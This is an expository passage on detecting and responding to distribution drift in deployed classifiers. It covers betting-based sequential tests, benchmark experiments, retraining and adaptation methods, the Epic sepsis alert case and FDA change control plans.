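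One remedy is to divide the 5% among all future tests, for instance by making the i-th test's share proportional to 1/i². The shares then add up to 5%, but the hundredth test gets only 0.0003%, so it requires very strong evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas found this remedy too conservative because it ignores the overlap between successive tests. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with fixed-size tests, which is that nobody knows in advance how much data it will take to detect a given change.

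### A test built from bets

A betting test turns the evidence for drift into a gambler's wealth, which an operator can check at any time. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the filter's error rate has risen above 10%. Let zₜ be 1 if the filter gets the t-th labelled comment wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Before seeing the label, the gambler chooses a bet b between 0 and 10. The label then multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

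1 + b(zₜ − 0.1)

The upper limit of 10 prevents negative wealth. With a bet of 2, each error multiplies wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and each correct answer multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1 and the gambler loses on average. Write Wₜ for wealth after t labels, the product of all the multipliers so far. When the error rate is 10% or less, then:

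E[Wₜ | everything before label t] ≤ Wₜ₋₁

A process with this property is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The test is called anytime-valid because this bound holds even if the operator inspects the result after every observation.

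To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. No stopping rule can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so expected wealth is still at most 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, expected wealth would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is a contradiction.

The argument requires only that, given everything before it, each comment has at most a 10% probability of an error, so the comments don't have to be independent. The gambler may also change the bet over time, as long as each bet depends only on earlier labels.

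How quickly the test detects drift depends on how wealth typically grows. Because the multipliers compound, the relevant figure is the average of their logarithms:

- At a 25% error rate: 0.25 × ln 2.8 + 0.75 × ln 0.8 = 0.090
- At a 10% error rate: 0.10 × ln 2.8 + 0.90 × ln 0.8 = −0.098

At a 25% error rate, wealth typically grows by about 9% per label and reaches 20 after ln 20 / 0.090, or about 33 labels. At 10%, it typically shrinks by about 9% per label, and its mean stays at 1 only because a few streams have unusually many errors by chance and reach very high wealth. Individual streams vary a lot. Three errors in a row at the start would raise wealth to 2.8³, or about 22, and trigger an alarm. At a 10% error rate, this happens in one of every 1,000 streams on average.

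A bet of 2 is too large for a small rise in the error rate. If the rate goes from 10% to 15%, the average logarithm is −0.035, so wealth usually shrinks even though the filter has got worse. The bet that makes wealth grow fastest is the rise in the error rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the old error rate. This gives 0.56 for a rise to 15% and 1.67 for a rise to 25%. Operators don't know the new rate in advance, so practical tests estimate a good bet from earlier labels. The following table shows the approximate number of labels before an alarm if the gambler uses the best bet from the start.

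| New error rate | False-alarm rate 5% (wealth 20) | 1% (wealth 100) | 0.01% (wealth 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 245 | 376 | 753 |
| 25% | 32 | 50 | 100 |
| 40% | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Making false alarms 500 times rarer only triples the delay. The size of the rise affects the delay much more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds this for a related detector, whose expected delay depends inversely on the increase in risk.

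These delays assume that drift begins when the gambler still has a wealth of 1. With a constant bet of 2, the gambler is almost bankrupt after 1,000 healthy comments. A jump to 25% would then take about 1,120 labels to detect.

Farran solves this by starting a new bet at every step. The bet that starts at step t gets a stake of 1/[t(t + 1)], and the stakes add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. For the filter, the stake at step 1,001 is about one millionth, but it grows fast enough after the jump to trigger an alarm in about 187 labels. The bets don't need to be tracked separately, because the new total is the sum of the old total and the new stake, multiplied by the latest multiplier.

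Farran's PITMonitor applies this idea to calibration. It records where each actual outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution, and bets that the pattern has changed. It can therefore detect a model that has become overconfident without becoming less accurate. In 10,000 simulated streams, its false-alarm rate was 3.8%, against a target of 5%, and it took 77 observations on average to detect an abrupt change, compared with 27 for ADWIN at its default settings. PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, and it can miss a change that follows a long stable period, because new outcomes gradually become part of the pattern it compares against.

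Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe starting a new test, with a wealth of 1, at every step. The operator raises an alarm when any of these tests reaches the threshold. This gives up the guarantee that there will probably never be a false alarm, but it does guarantee that the average time to a false alarm is at least as many labels as the threshold. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 labels, which is useless. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000, and the test still detects a jump to 25% in about 100 labels, however long the filter was healthy beforehand.

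### Testing for harm

A test against a 10% baseline will also detect a rise to 10.5%, after about 22,000 labels with the best bet, but few operators would retrain a filter for so small a change. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the risk (the expected loss, here the error rate) has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the bet is against an error rate of 15% instead of 10%. Detecting a jump to 25% then takes about 89 labels with the best bet, compared with 32 without the tolerance.

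The old error rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a finite sample. Their procedure handles this in three steps:

1. Use the old labelled sample to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the old error rate.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L on the new error rate. This bound must be valid at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

One way to obtain L is to run a betting test against each candidate error rate and take the lowest candidate that has not been rejected. If the change is harmless, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the false-alarm rate is at most the sum of their error probabilities, such as 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. In one of the paper's simulations with 1,000 old labels, U was about 2.5 points above the estimate. With a similar margin and a tolerance of 5 points, a filter with a measured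 error rate of 10% would trigger an alarm once L passed 17.5%.

The paper's image experiments show that the visible size of a change is a poor predictor of its harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then distorted the test images. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance, although this looks to a person like the mildest distortion. In a separate experiment that added fog to photographs, only the densest of three levels was consistently harmful. A two-sample test on the pixels would presumably have detected all these distortions.

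A betting-based test can separate harmful from harmless change only if the hypothesis under test includes the tolerated increase in error. Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales, which bet that the data no longer come from one constant distribution. The martingales' wealth behaved similarly in two slow drifts, although only one of them substantially increased the error rate.

Their guarantee holds even if the error rate keeps changing, but the test is then about the average error rate since monitoring began. After 1,000 comments at 10%, an error rate of 25% has to last for another 500 comments before this average passes 15%. Even an operator who knew the exact error rates would have to wait that long. Starting new tests regularly avoids this dilution but gives only the weaker guarantee described above.

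### Detection with few labels or none

None of these tests needs a label for every comment. If moderators label a random 1% of comments, 33 labels correspond to 3,300 comments, or about three days of comments on a site that receives 1,000 a day. Any wait for the labels adds to the delay.

Amoukou and colleagues avoid needing new labels by training a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. These predictions can be inaccurate as long as they separate inputs with high errors from inputs with low ones. In the tests on tabular data, they explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. The method uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, such that at most 20% of the inputs above it actually have low errors. In deployment, it tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off and subtracts the share of old inputs that were above it despite having low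 errors. It raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound on the result exceeds the corresponding old rate by more than the tolerance.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of inputs wrongly placed above the cut-off does not grow, on average, during deployment. This assumption could fail if users start posting comments that resemble the filter's past mistakes but that the filter handles correctly. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in realistic tests. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the method can still miss changes such as the jibe that became abuse.

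*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many synthetic ones from another model, such as an LLM. Suppose the synthetic labels imply a 14% error rate on 1,500 new comments. On another 100 comments with both kinds of label, the human labels give an error rate of 12% and the synthetic labels give 9%. The synthetic labels seem to understate the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 17%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the synthetic labels are, provided that both sets of comments are random samples of current comments, and better synthetic labels make it more precise. Because the human labels are new, the correction also reflects any change in what people count as abuse.

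Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into the rule that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. They monitored an LLM that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. The risk passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. This improvement is modest, and their default settings allow a false-alarm rate of 25%. The alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model.

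Choosing which comments to label can save more labels. When the jibe became abuse, the filter's overall error rate rose from 11% to 16%. A betting test on randomly chosen comments, with the best bet and a 5% false-alarm rate, would need about 263 labels to detect this. Among unflagged comments, the share that were abusive rose from 2.4% to 8.4%, and the same kind of test on those comments alone would need only about 63. But that test would miss a rise in wrongly flagged comments. An operator who also wants to detect that can run a separate test on flagged comments and give each test half of the 5% false-alarm rate, which raises the labels needed for the unflagged test from 63 to about 78.

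## Controlled experiments on detecting drift and updating classifiers

To judge whether a drift detector is useful, an operator needs to know how often it finds real changes and whether the classifier improves after the resulting update, as well as how often it raises false alarms. Experiments can measure the first two if the researchers know when the data changed, so most researchers create the change themselves.

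### Simulated changes in images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detectors that need no new labels. They trained classifiers on two image collections, handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test sets, for instance by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some images of one class. Each detector compared unaltered images with 10 to 10,000 images from an altered set, at a 5% significance level.

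The best detector ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's predicted probability for each of the ten classes. It raised an alarm if any test was significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The table shows how often three of the detectors raised an alarm, averaged over all the simulated changes.

| What the detector compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
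|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Outputs of a new classifier trained to separate old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 1,000 images, the best detector found strong rotations, shifts and zooms in 97% of runs. It found faint noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images.

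Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected this, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests also found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of the digit collection, although these are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

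To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues selected the images that looked most typical of the new data and compared the original classifier's predictions with those images' true labels. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For a comment filter, such a check would help when new slang appears, but not with the jibe that became abuse. The experiments did not cover this kind of concept drift, because none of the alterations changed an image's correct label.

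### Missing and late labels

Detectors that monitor errors can find concept drift, but they need labels. Alencar and colleagues tested how well 16 detector set-ups work when labels are scarce or late. They used seven types of synthetic stream, each with 100,000 items and four drifts, one after every 20,000 items. The drifts were either instantaneous or spread over 500 items. In one experiment, 95% to 99% of the labels never arrived, and in the other, all the labels arrived 1,000 to 10,000 items late. They ran each combination 30 times and replaced the classifier with a new one after every alarm.

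The following table gives median results for sudden drifts when labels arrive 10,000 items late, on the five streams where most detectors did well. RDDM is a later variant of DDM, run here with DDM's original limits. STUDD detects drift without labels by training a second model to imitate the classifier and raising an alarm when the imitation gets worse.

| Detector | Real drifts found (of 4) | Total alarms |
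|---|---|---|
| RDDM | 4 | 4 |
| ADWIN | 4 | 4–11 |
| DDM | 4 | 4–17 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on windows of 10 | 4 | 70–295 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test on windows of 10 | 4 | 1,559–2,577 |
| STUDD | 0–2 | 0–2 |

Alencar and colleagues conclude that detection under these conditions is still an open problem. That seems too harsh for RDDM on these five streams, where it found every drift without a false alarm, though it found only two of the four drifts on the other two streams. On the five streams, its alarms came about 10,080 to 10,350 items after the drift, so nearly all of the delay was the wait for labels. That wait lowers accuracy whichever detector is used. In a demonstration with ADWIN, the classifier's accuracy over the whole stream was 81% with immediate labels and 66% with late ones.

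Missing labels impaired detection more than late ones. With 99% of labels missing, ADWIN typically found all four sudden drifts on two of the seven streams, and one or none on the others. STUDD typically found none on any stream. The Wilcoxon test again found all four on every stream, but raised between 1,760 and 3,100 alarms. Since only about 1,000 labels remained, it must have raised alarms on unlabelled items too, which makes the alarm counts from this experiment hard to interpret.

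### What a known change point can show

Researchers can count hits, misses and false alarms exactly on a synthetic stream because they know when the concept changed, which is rarely recorded for real streams. These counts can mislead if read separately. For example, the Wilcoxon test found every drift because it raised alarms constantly. It also had the shortest recorded delay, averaging less than one item, although no label from the new concept had arrived by then.

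A classifier's accuracy doesn't reliably measure how well its drift detector works. Alencar and colleagues note that a detector with many false alarms can still produce high accuracy, because each alarm leads to a new model.

Synthetic streams also can't show how often drift happens in practice or how large it usually is, because the researchers choose both. Four drifts in 100,000 items may be far too many for a comment filter, and a detector tuned for such a stream would then be too sensitive.

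Real datasets may contain no harmful change. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened five datasets for a change that measurably hurt a deployed model, and rejected three. In a set of 590,000 payment transactions, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly, but accuracy did not consistently fall. In a set of pump-sensor readings, the task was so easy that accuracy stayed above 99.9% throughout. Dasari suspects that some published results on adapting to drift come from datasets with similar problems.

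### Testing in time order

In test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, each item first tests the model and then trains it:

1. The model predicts the label of the next item.
2. The true label arrives, and the evaluator records the loss.
3. The model trains on the item, and the process repeats.

The model is therefore never tested on an item it has already trained on. Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe three ways to summarise the losses: average all of them, average only a recent window, or give older losses less weight. The choice matters after a drift. If a filter has a 10% error rate on 10,000 comments and then 25% on the next 1,000, the overall average is only 11.4%, while the average over the last 1,000 is 25%.

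Late labels complicate this procedure. The evaluator can store each prediction until its label arrives, but by then the model may have changed, in which case the score applies to an older version. Alencar and colleagues describe a remedy in which newer versions of the model predict the same item again until its label arrives.

Many studies shuffle all their data and set aside a random part for testing, which hides drift. Suppose users of a site invent a new insult every month. A random split of a year's comments puts examples of all twelve insults into the training set, including December's. Training the filter on January to November and testing it on December is closer to deployment, where the filter has to classify comments containing insults that were not in its training data.

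*SEROA* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify the type of service behind encrypted internet traffic. All three had macro-F1 scores (an average over classes that combines precision and recall) above 90% on a random split, but their scores fell to about 75% on a split by time.

Examples from a later period might also be harder, which would lower the score without any drift. To check for this, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) also trained models on examples from the later period in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of six tasks such as classifying satellite images by land use and predicting deaths in hospital. They concluded that drift caused the drops they found. After ordinary training on the earlier years, scores were 4 to 18 points lower on later years than on unseen examples from the training years. The paper's headline figure is an average drop of 20%, but these results imply about 15% in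 relative terms. Yao and colleagues chose datasets with clear, gradual drops, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common such drops are.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) extended this approach by training a model on data up to each of many cutoff dates and testing it on every period before and after. When the task was to tell male from female pupils in a century of American school portraits, the most accurate models lost the most accuracy. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns anywhere in an image, fell from about 93% accuracy in the training period to 79% in later years. A small network without this ability fell from 69% to 62%.

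Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider more than accuracy at training time, because the features that help most in one period may be the first to go out of date. This advice is reasonable for a model that will be used for decades, since the accuracy gap between the models closed over the longest time spans. But the convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate on average in later years, so a smaller drop in accuracy is a poor reason to choose the less accurate model.

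The pattern also did not appear when models sorted research preprints into seven subjects. All the main types of model did about equally well and lost about 3 points. They all used a language model that had already learned the vocabulary of later years, so this test may understate how much drift would hurt a model built only from earlier text.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest way to update a classifier is to retrain it at fixed intervals. The alternative is to retrain after a detector raises an alarm, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls informed retraining.

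An alarm can trigger retraining sooner than a fixed schedule after a large change, but later after a small one. If moderators label 10 comments a day and the operator retrains every 30 days, retraining happens on average 15 days, or 150 labels, after a change at a random moment. The alarm's betting test needs about 32 labels to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 25%, but 245 to detect a rise to 15%. A fast alarm leaves little new data for retraining. In the 25% case, retraining on the latest 300 labels right after the alarm would use about 268 labels from before the change.

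Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 runs with a simple linear classifier. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model replaced the old one after a delay. One policy spread the retrainings evenly over the stream. Another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 items passed a threshold, and a third retrained when ADWIN raised an alarm. The table shows accuracy after the drift on synthetic streams, for models that did not learn between retrainings.

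| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| No retraining | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The fixed schedule clearly performed best under sudden and gradual drift. The error threshold did slightly better when the concept switched back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on streams built from network-intrusion and loan data. Those streams are partly artificial too, since Dasari joined data from different periods and added simulated drift.

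The policies based on alarms failed for different reasons. One retrained when the average error over 200 items exceeded 27%, but the normal error rate was 23.8%. The standard error of that average is √(0.238 × 0.762 / 200), or about 3 points, so chance would often push it over the threshold. With fast deployment, this policy used up all its retrainings before the drift. With slower deployment, its accuracy after a sudden drift rose from 49% to 72%, because no new retraining could start while another was in progress, which left some for later. ADWIN triggered too few retrainings under gradual drift, using only 30% of those permitted. But on the payment data, where fraud was rare, it used up its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

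These results are good evidence for retraining on a schedule by default. They are weaker evidence against alarms in general, because a less sensitive threshold, or reserving some retrainings for a schedule, might have avoided the worst failures. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with extra retraining after alarms but did not test this combination.

A schedule can also fail if deployment is slow. In some runs, retraining was scheduled every 500 items, but each new model took 520 items to train and deploy, so every second retraining was skipped.

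The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model also learned from every new label as it arrived. On the synthetic streams, accuracy was 77% under every policy, including no retraining. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered accuracy slightly, from 71.5% with no retraining to 70.2%, because each full retraining used only a small set of recent data and discarded what the model had already learned. But these runs assumed that every item is labeled immediately, so a comment site that labels only 1% of its comments, days later, can't update its filter this way.

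### Sliding windows, decay weights and ensembles

Whatever triggers the retraining, the operator has to choose how much old data to include. Using the full history is safest if nothing has changed, but it slows adaptation. Suppose moderators label the same number of comments containing the jibe each month, calling them acceptable for the first twelve months and abusive from then on. With the full history, the old labels outnumber the new ones for another twelve months, and a filter that follows the majority keeps accepting the jibe during that time.

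A sliding window discards data older than a set age. With a three-month window, the new labels form a majority after a month and a half. Decay weights reduce the influence of old data gradually. If each month's labels count 80% as much as the next month's, the new labels outweigh the old ones after about three months.

Shorter windows adapt faster but give noisier estimates. Suppose the share of moderators who consider the jibe abusive rises steadily by v per label, and the operator estimates it from the last w labels. The estimate lags behind by about vw/2 and has a sampling variance of about s²/w, where s² is the variance of a single label. The expected squared error is therefore:

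(vw/2)² + s²/w

The error is smallest when w = (2s²/v²)^(1/3). If the share rises by one percentage point every 100 labels and s² is 0.25, the best window is about 370 labels. If the rise is ten times slower, the best window is about 1,700 labels, so no fixed window suits both cases.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) estimates the best training weights from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It applies them to the final layer of models from *Wild-Time* on the school portraits, and reports that this corrects changes that other methods do not. When a change is abrupt, *dashi* (2026), a software library for describing dataset shift, recommends using separate models for the periods before and after the change, or giving more weight to data from after it.

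A weighted ensemble avoids committing to one window. A simple version works as follows:

1. Train a new model on each block of recent data and keep the older models.
2. Combine the models' predictions by weighted vote.
3. When a new label arrives, halve the weight of every model that got it wrong.

Suppose a filter trained on the old standard now has a 16% error rate and one trained on the new standard has 11%. After 100 labels, the old filter has made about five more mistakes than the new one, so the new one has about 2⁵, or 32, times as much weight. If the old standard returns, the old filter can regain influence without retraining, unless its weight has become too small.

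Cabrera Martin and colleagues report in their survey that adaptive ensembles consistently do better than static models when inputs and concepts both change. They also note that the field lacks standard benchmarks, so the survey's finding is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with scheduled retraining under the same labelling budget.

### Fine-tuning and replay

Fine-tuning continues to train an existing model on new data, which is cheaper than starting again. The risk is that the model loses skills that it still needs, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A filter fine-tuned only on this month's slang might get worse at recognising ordinary insults. Replay reduces this risk by storing some old examples in a buffer and training on both sets:

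total loss = average loss on new data + average loss on the buffer

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including fine-tuning and A-GEM, which uses stored examples to limit forgetting. In their main test, no method saw any data from the later years. Fine-tuning trained the model on the earlier periods in order, so the most recent of these had the most influence. The scores below are for the later years. They are accuracies, except for hospital deaths, where the measure is the area under the ROC curve (50% is chance and 100% is perfect).

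| Task | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | A-GEM | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | 79.5 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Land use | 54.1 | 44.3 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 59.1 |
| Hospital deaths | 72.9 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| News categories | 70.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Preprint subjects | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning gained more than 4 points on preprint subjects but lost almost 10 on land use, and stored examples did not prevent that loss. Weight averaging, which averages a model's parameters from several moments in training, did best on the portraits but worse than ordinary training on three other tasks. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each score averages three runs and the standard deviation across runs for ordinary training was 6 points on the portraits and 9 on hospital deaths. It was only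 0.25 points on land use, so the loss there is unlikely to be due to chance.

Methods that look for features that work equally well in every past period could also make performance worse. One of them, IRM-T, scored 35.8% at classifying preprints by subject, 10 points below ordinary training. Yao and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently better than ordinary training. Most results were similar when they updated the models regularly and tested them on the next few periods.

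*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) finds that an apparently permanent performance gap between old and new periods on this benchmark often reflects slow adaptation rather than a complete failure to generalise. If so, a single average over later years is a poor summary, because it does not distinguish a model that catches up after a year from one that never does.

Under concept drift, replay may train a classifier on outdated labels from its buffer. If the buffer holds 100 comments with the jibe labelled acceptable, and 100 new comments have it labelled abusive, training on both teaches the filter that the jibe is abusive half the time. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) test the model's outputs for signs that a class has changed. When the test suggests a change, their method replaces that class's old examples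 in the buffer with a few newly labelled ones.

On four image benchmarks with simulated changes, this method was as accurate as retraining on newly labelled data, with orders of magnitude fewer labels and less computation. In these benchmarks, however, the images of a class look different after the change. The method starts an update only when it detects such a difference, so it would leave the old labels for the jibe in the buffer. If norms changed, moderators would have to relabel some of the stored comments.

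### Test-time adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, often without any labels. One version minimises entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If a filter gives a comment a probability p of being abusive, the entropy of that prediction is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at p = 50% and falls to zero when the filter is certain. The procedure has three steps:

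1. Run the filter on a batch of new comments and calculate the average entropy.
2. Adjust a small set of the model's parameters to reduce that average.
3. Use the adjusted model for this batch or the next.

The slope of H is ln((1 − p)/p), which is positive below 50% and negative above it, so reducing entropy for a single comment moves a prediction of 60% towards 100% and one of 30% towards 0%. This can help under data drift, for example when fog blurs a camera's images but the model's best guesses are still mostly right. The confident guesses then act as substitute labels for the new conditions.

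Entropy minimisation does harm when the filter's guesses are wrong. If the filter gives the jibe a 30% probability of being abusive, entropy minimisation makes it more certain that the jibe is acceptable, even if users now consider it abusive. A model can also reach zero entropy by confidently giving every comment the same label. Limiting which parameters can change reduces this risk.

Ashrafee and colleagues similarly distinguish test-time adaptation, which adjusts quickly to new inputs, from the longer-term work of replacing outdated knowledge. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Dasari included entropy minimisation in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether its benefits under data drift would outweigh the harm from confident mistakes.

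### Separating input changes from label changes in tables

A method that adapts only to new inputs may do well on one benchmark and badly on another, depending on whether P(x) or P(y|x) changed. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a study of tabular datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for describing such changes more precisely. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined a larger set of 7,650 naturally occurring shifts between places, from three datasets. It notes that most research has focused on changes in P(x), which dominate in images and text, and that work on changes in P(y|x) is still limited.

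In tabular data, P(y|x) can change because a relevant variable is missing, like the date in the weather example. Two people with the same recorded age, education and job may have different chances of a high income if they live in places with different costs and wages. Old data from one place may then be of little use for predicting incomes in the other.

As a remedy, the study uses an LLM to convert each row into a numerical representation. The LLM can use the meaning of the columns and added information about the place, which may substitute for some of the missing variables, but not necessarily the important ones. Because the shifts are between places, the results don't show how quickly such relations change over time.

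## Records of deployed classifiers in medicine, security and content moderation

Hospitals, security companies and websites have to work out after the fact, from incomplete records, what changed, whereas researchers who create a synthetic stream choose the changes themselves. Sometimes the only change is in how staff or software record events. This can look like any other kind of drift but may need a different remedy.

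### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment helps. Many US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched these alerts off after nurses reported that there were too many.

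Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chairs the hospital committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to the COVID-19 pandemic in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital, and that this altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now be a symptom of the virus. If so, both P(x) and P(y|x) changed.

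In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. The table compares the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
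| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of this rise occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients stayed away. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts a day, equivalent to 14% of those patients. The other 410 alerts must reflect new patients or higher scores.

These counts show that the inputs changed, but not that P(y|x) did, because Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct. The extra patients may really have been as ill as the alerts indicated. Finlayson and colleagues give no figures for the changed meaning of fever, so the case for concept drift rests on clinical judgement. Concept drift is plausible, but the alert counts would look the same without it. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff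 are short of time, and that hospitals designed their responses around bacterial sepsis.

The model was also inaccurate before the pandemic. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent evaluation found a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert. The evaluation used data from 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. A hospital that blamed only the pandemic for the model's errors might therefore have wrongly expected the alerts to become reliable afterward.

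### Changes in records, treatment and definitions

Finlayson and colleagues also list less dramatic changes that can make a clinical model fail. The table sorts some of their examples by what changes.

| Event | What changes |
|---|---|
| A hospital moves from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes | Recording practice: the same illness gets a different code |
| An update to the record system redefines a variable | Recording practice: the same patient produces a different input |
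| A city hospital takes over rural clinics | Inputs, and possibly class shares |
| A laboratory adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage | Inputs, and what a detectable level implies about the patient |
| More patients take statins | P(y\|x): the same risk factors lead to fewer heart attacks |
| Insurers pay more for sepsis than for other causes of death | Recorded labels: doctors document more sepsis |
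| A new psychiatric manual creates the category "autism spectrum disorder" | Definition of the label |

If a software update switches temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a healthy patient's reading goes from 37 to 98.6, and a model that treats anything above 38 as a fever flags every patient. Converting the units fixes this faster than retraining would. Monitors that compare old and new inputs work well here because the change is large and can be detected without labels. Finlayson and colleagues recommend checking how each variable carries over before a new record system goes live, and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs afterwards.

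Changes in payment rules are harder to deal with. If a new rule leads doctors to record sepsis in patients they would previously have given another diagnosis, a sepsis model will appear to miss more cases even though patients are no sicker. Retraining on the new records would teach the model the billing practice. Whether this improves the model depends on whether the hospital wants to predict illness or documentation.

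Small changes can add up over a decade. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010 on admissions from 2017–2019, with an alert threshold of 10% risk. Per 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than on the 2008–2010 admissions.

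Decision curve analysis puts both kinds of error on one scale. It is among the methods that Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, apply to models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. For a risk threshold t and n patients:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

Staff who act on a 10% risk implicitly accept nine false alarms to catch one case. Seven extra false alarms therefore count as 7/9 of a missed case, and the old model's total loss is equivalent to about 1.8 missed cases per 100 patients.

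The study also tested a method that uses 1,500 unlabeled recent admissions to align old and new inputs. The resulting model missed about as many cases as one trained in the ordinary way on data from 2008–2016. In theory, this result is expected if P(y|x) had changed, but the error counts alone are not enough to distinguish new kinds of patient from new treatments or recording habits.

### US rules for updating medical models

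A manufacturer that updates the model in a medical device may need permission from the regulator each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way to get permission for future updates in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan contain three parts:

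- A description of the planned modifications. For a sepsis model, this might be annual retraining on recent patients.
- A protocol for developing, validating and introducing them. It might require each new version to find at least 80% of cases in a recent test set.
- An assessment of their impact, including risks such as lower accuracy for a small group of patients.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still need a new application, and every update has to keep the device within its intended use. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has already authorised plans under all three of its main routes to market.

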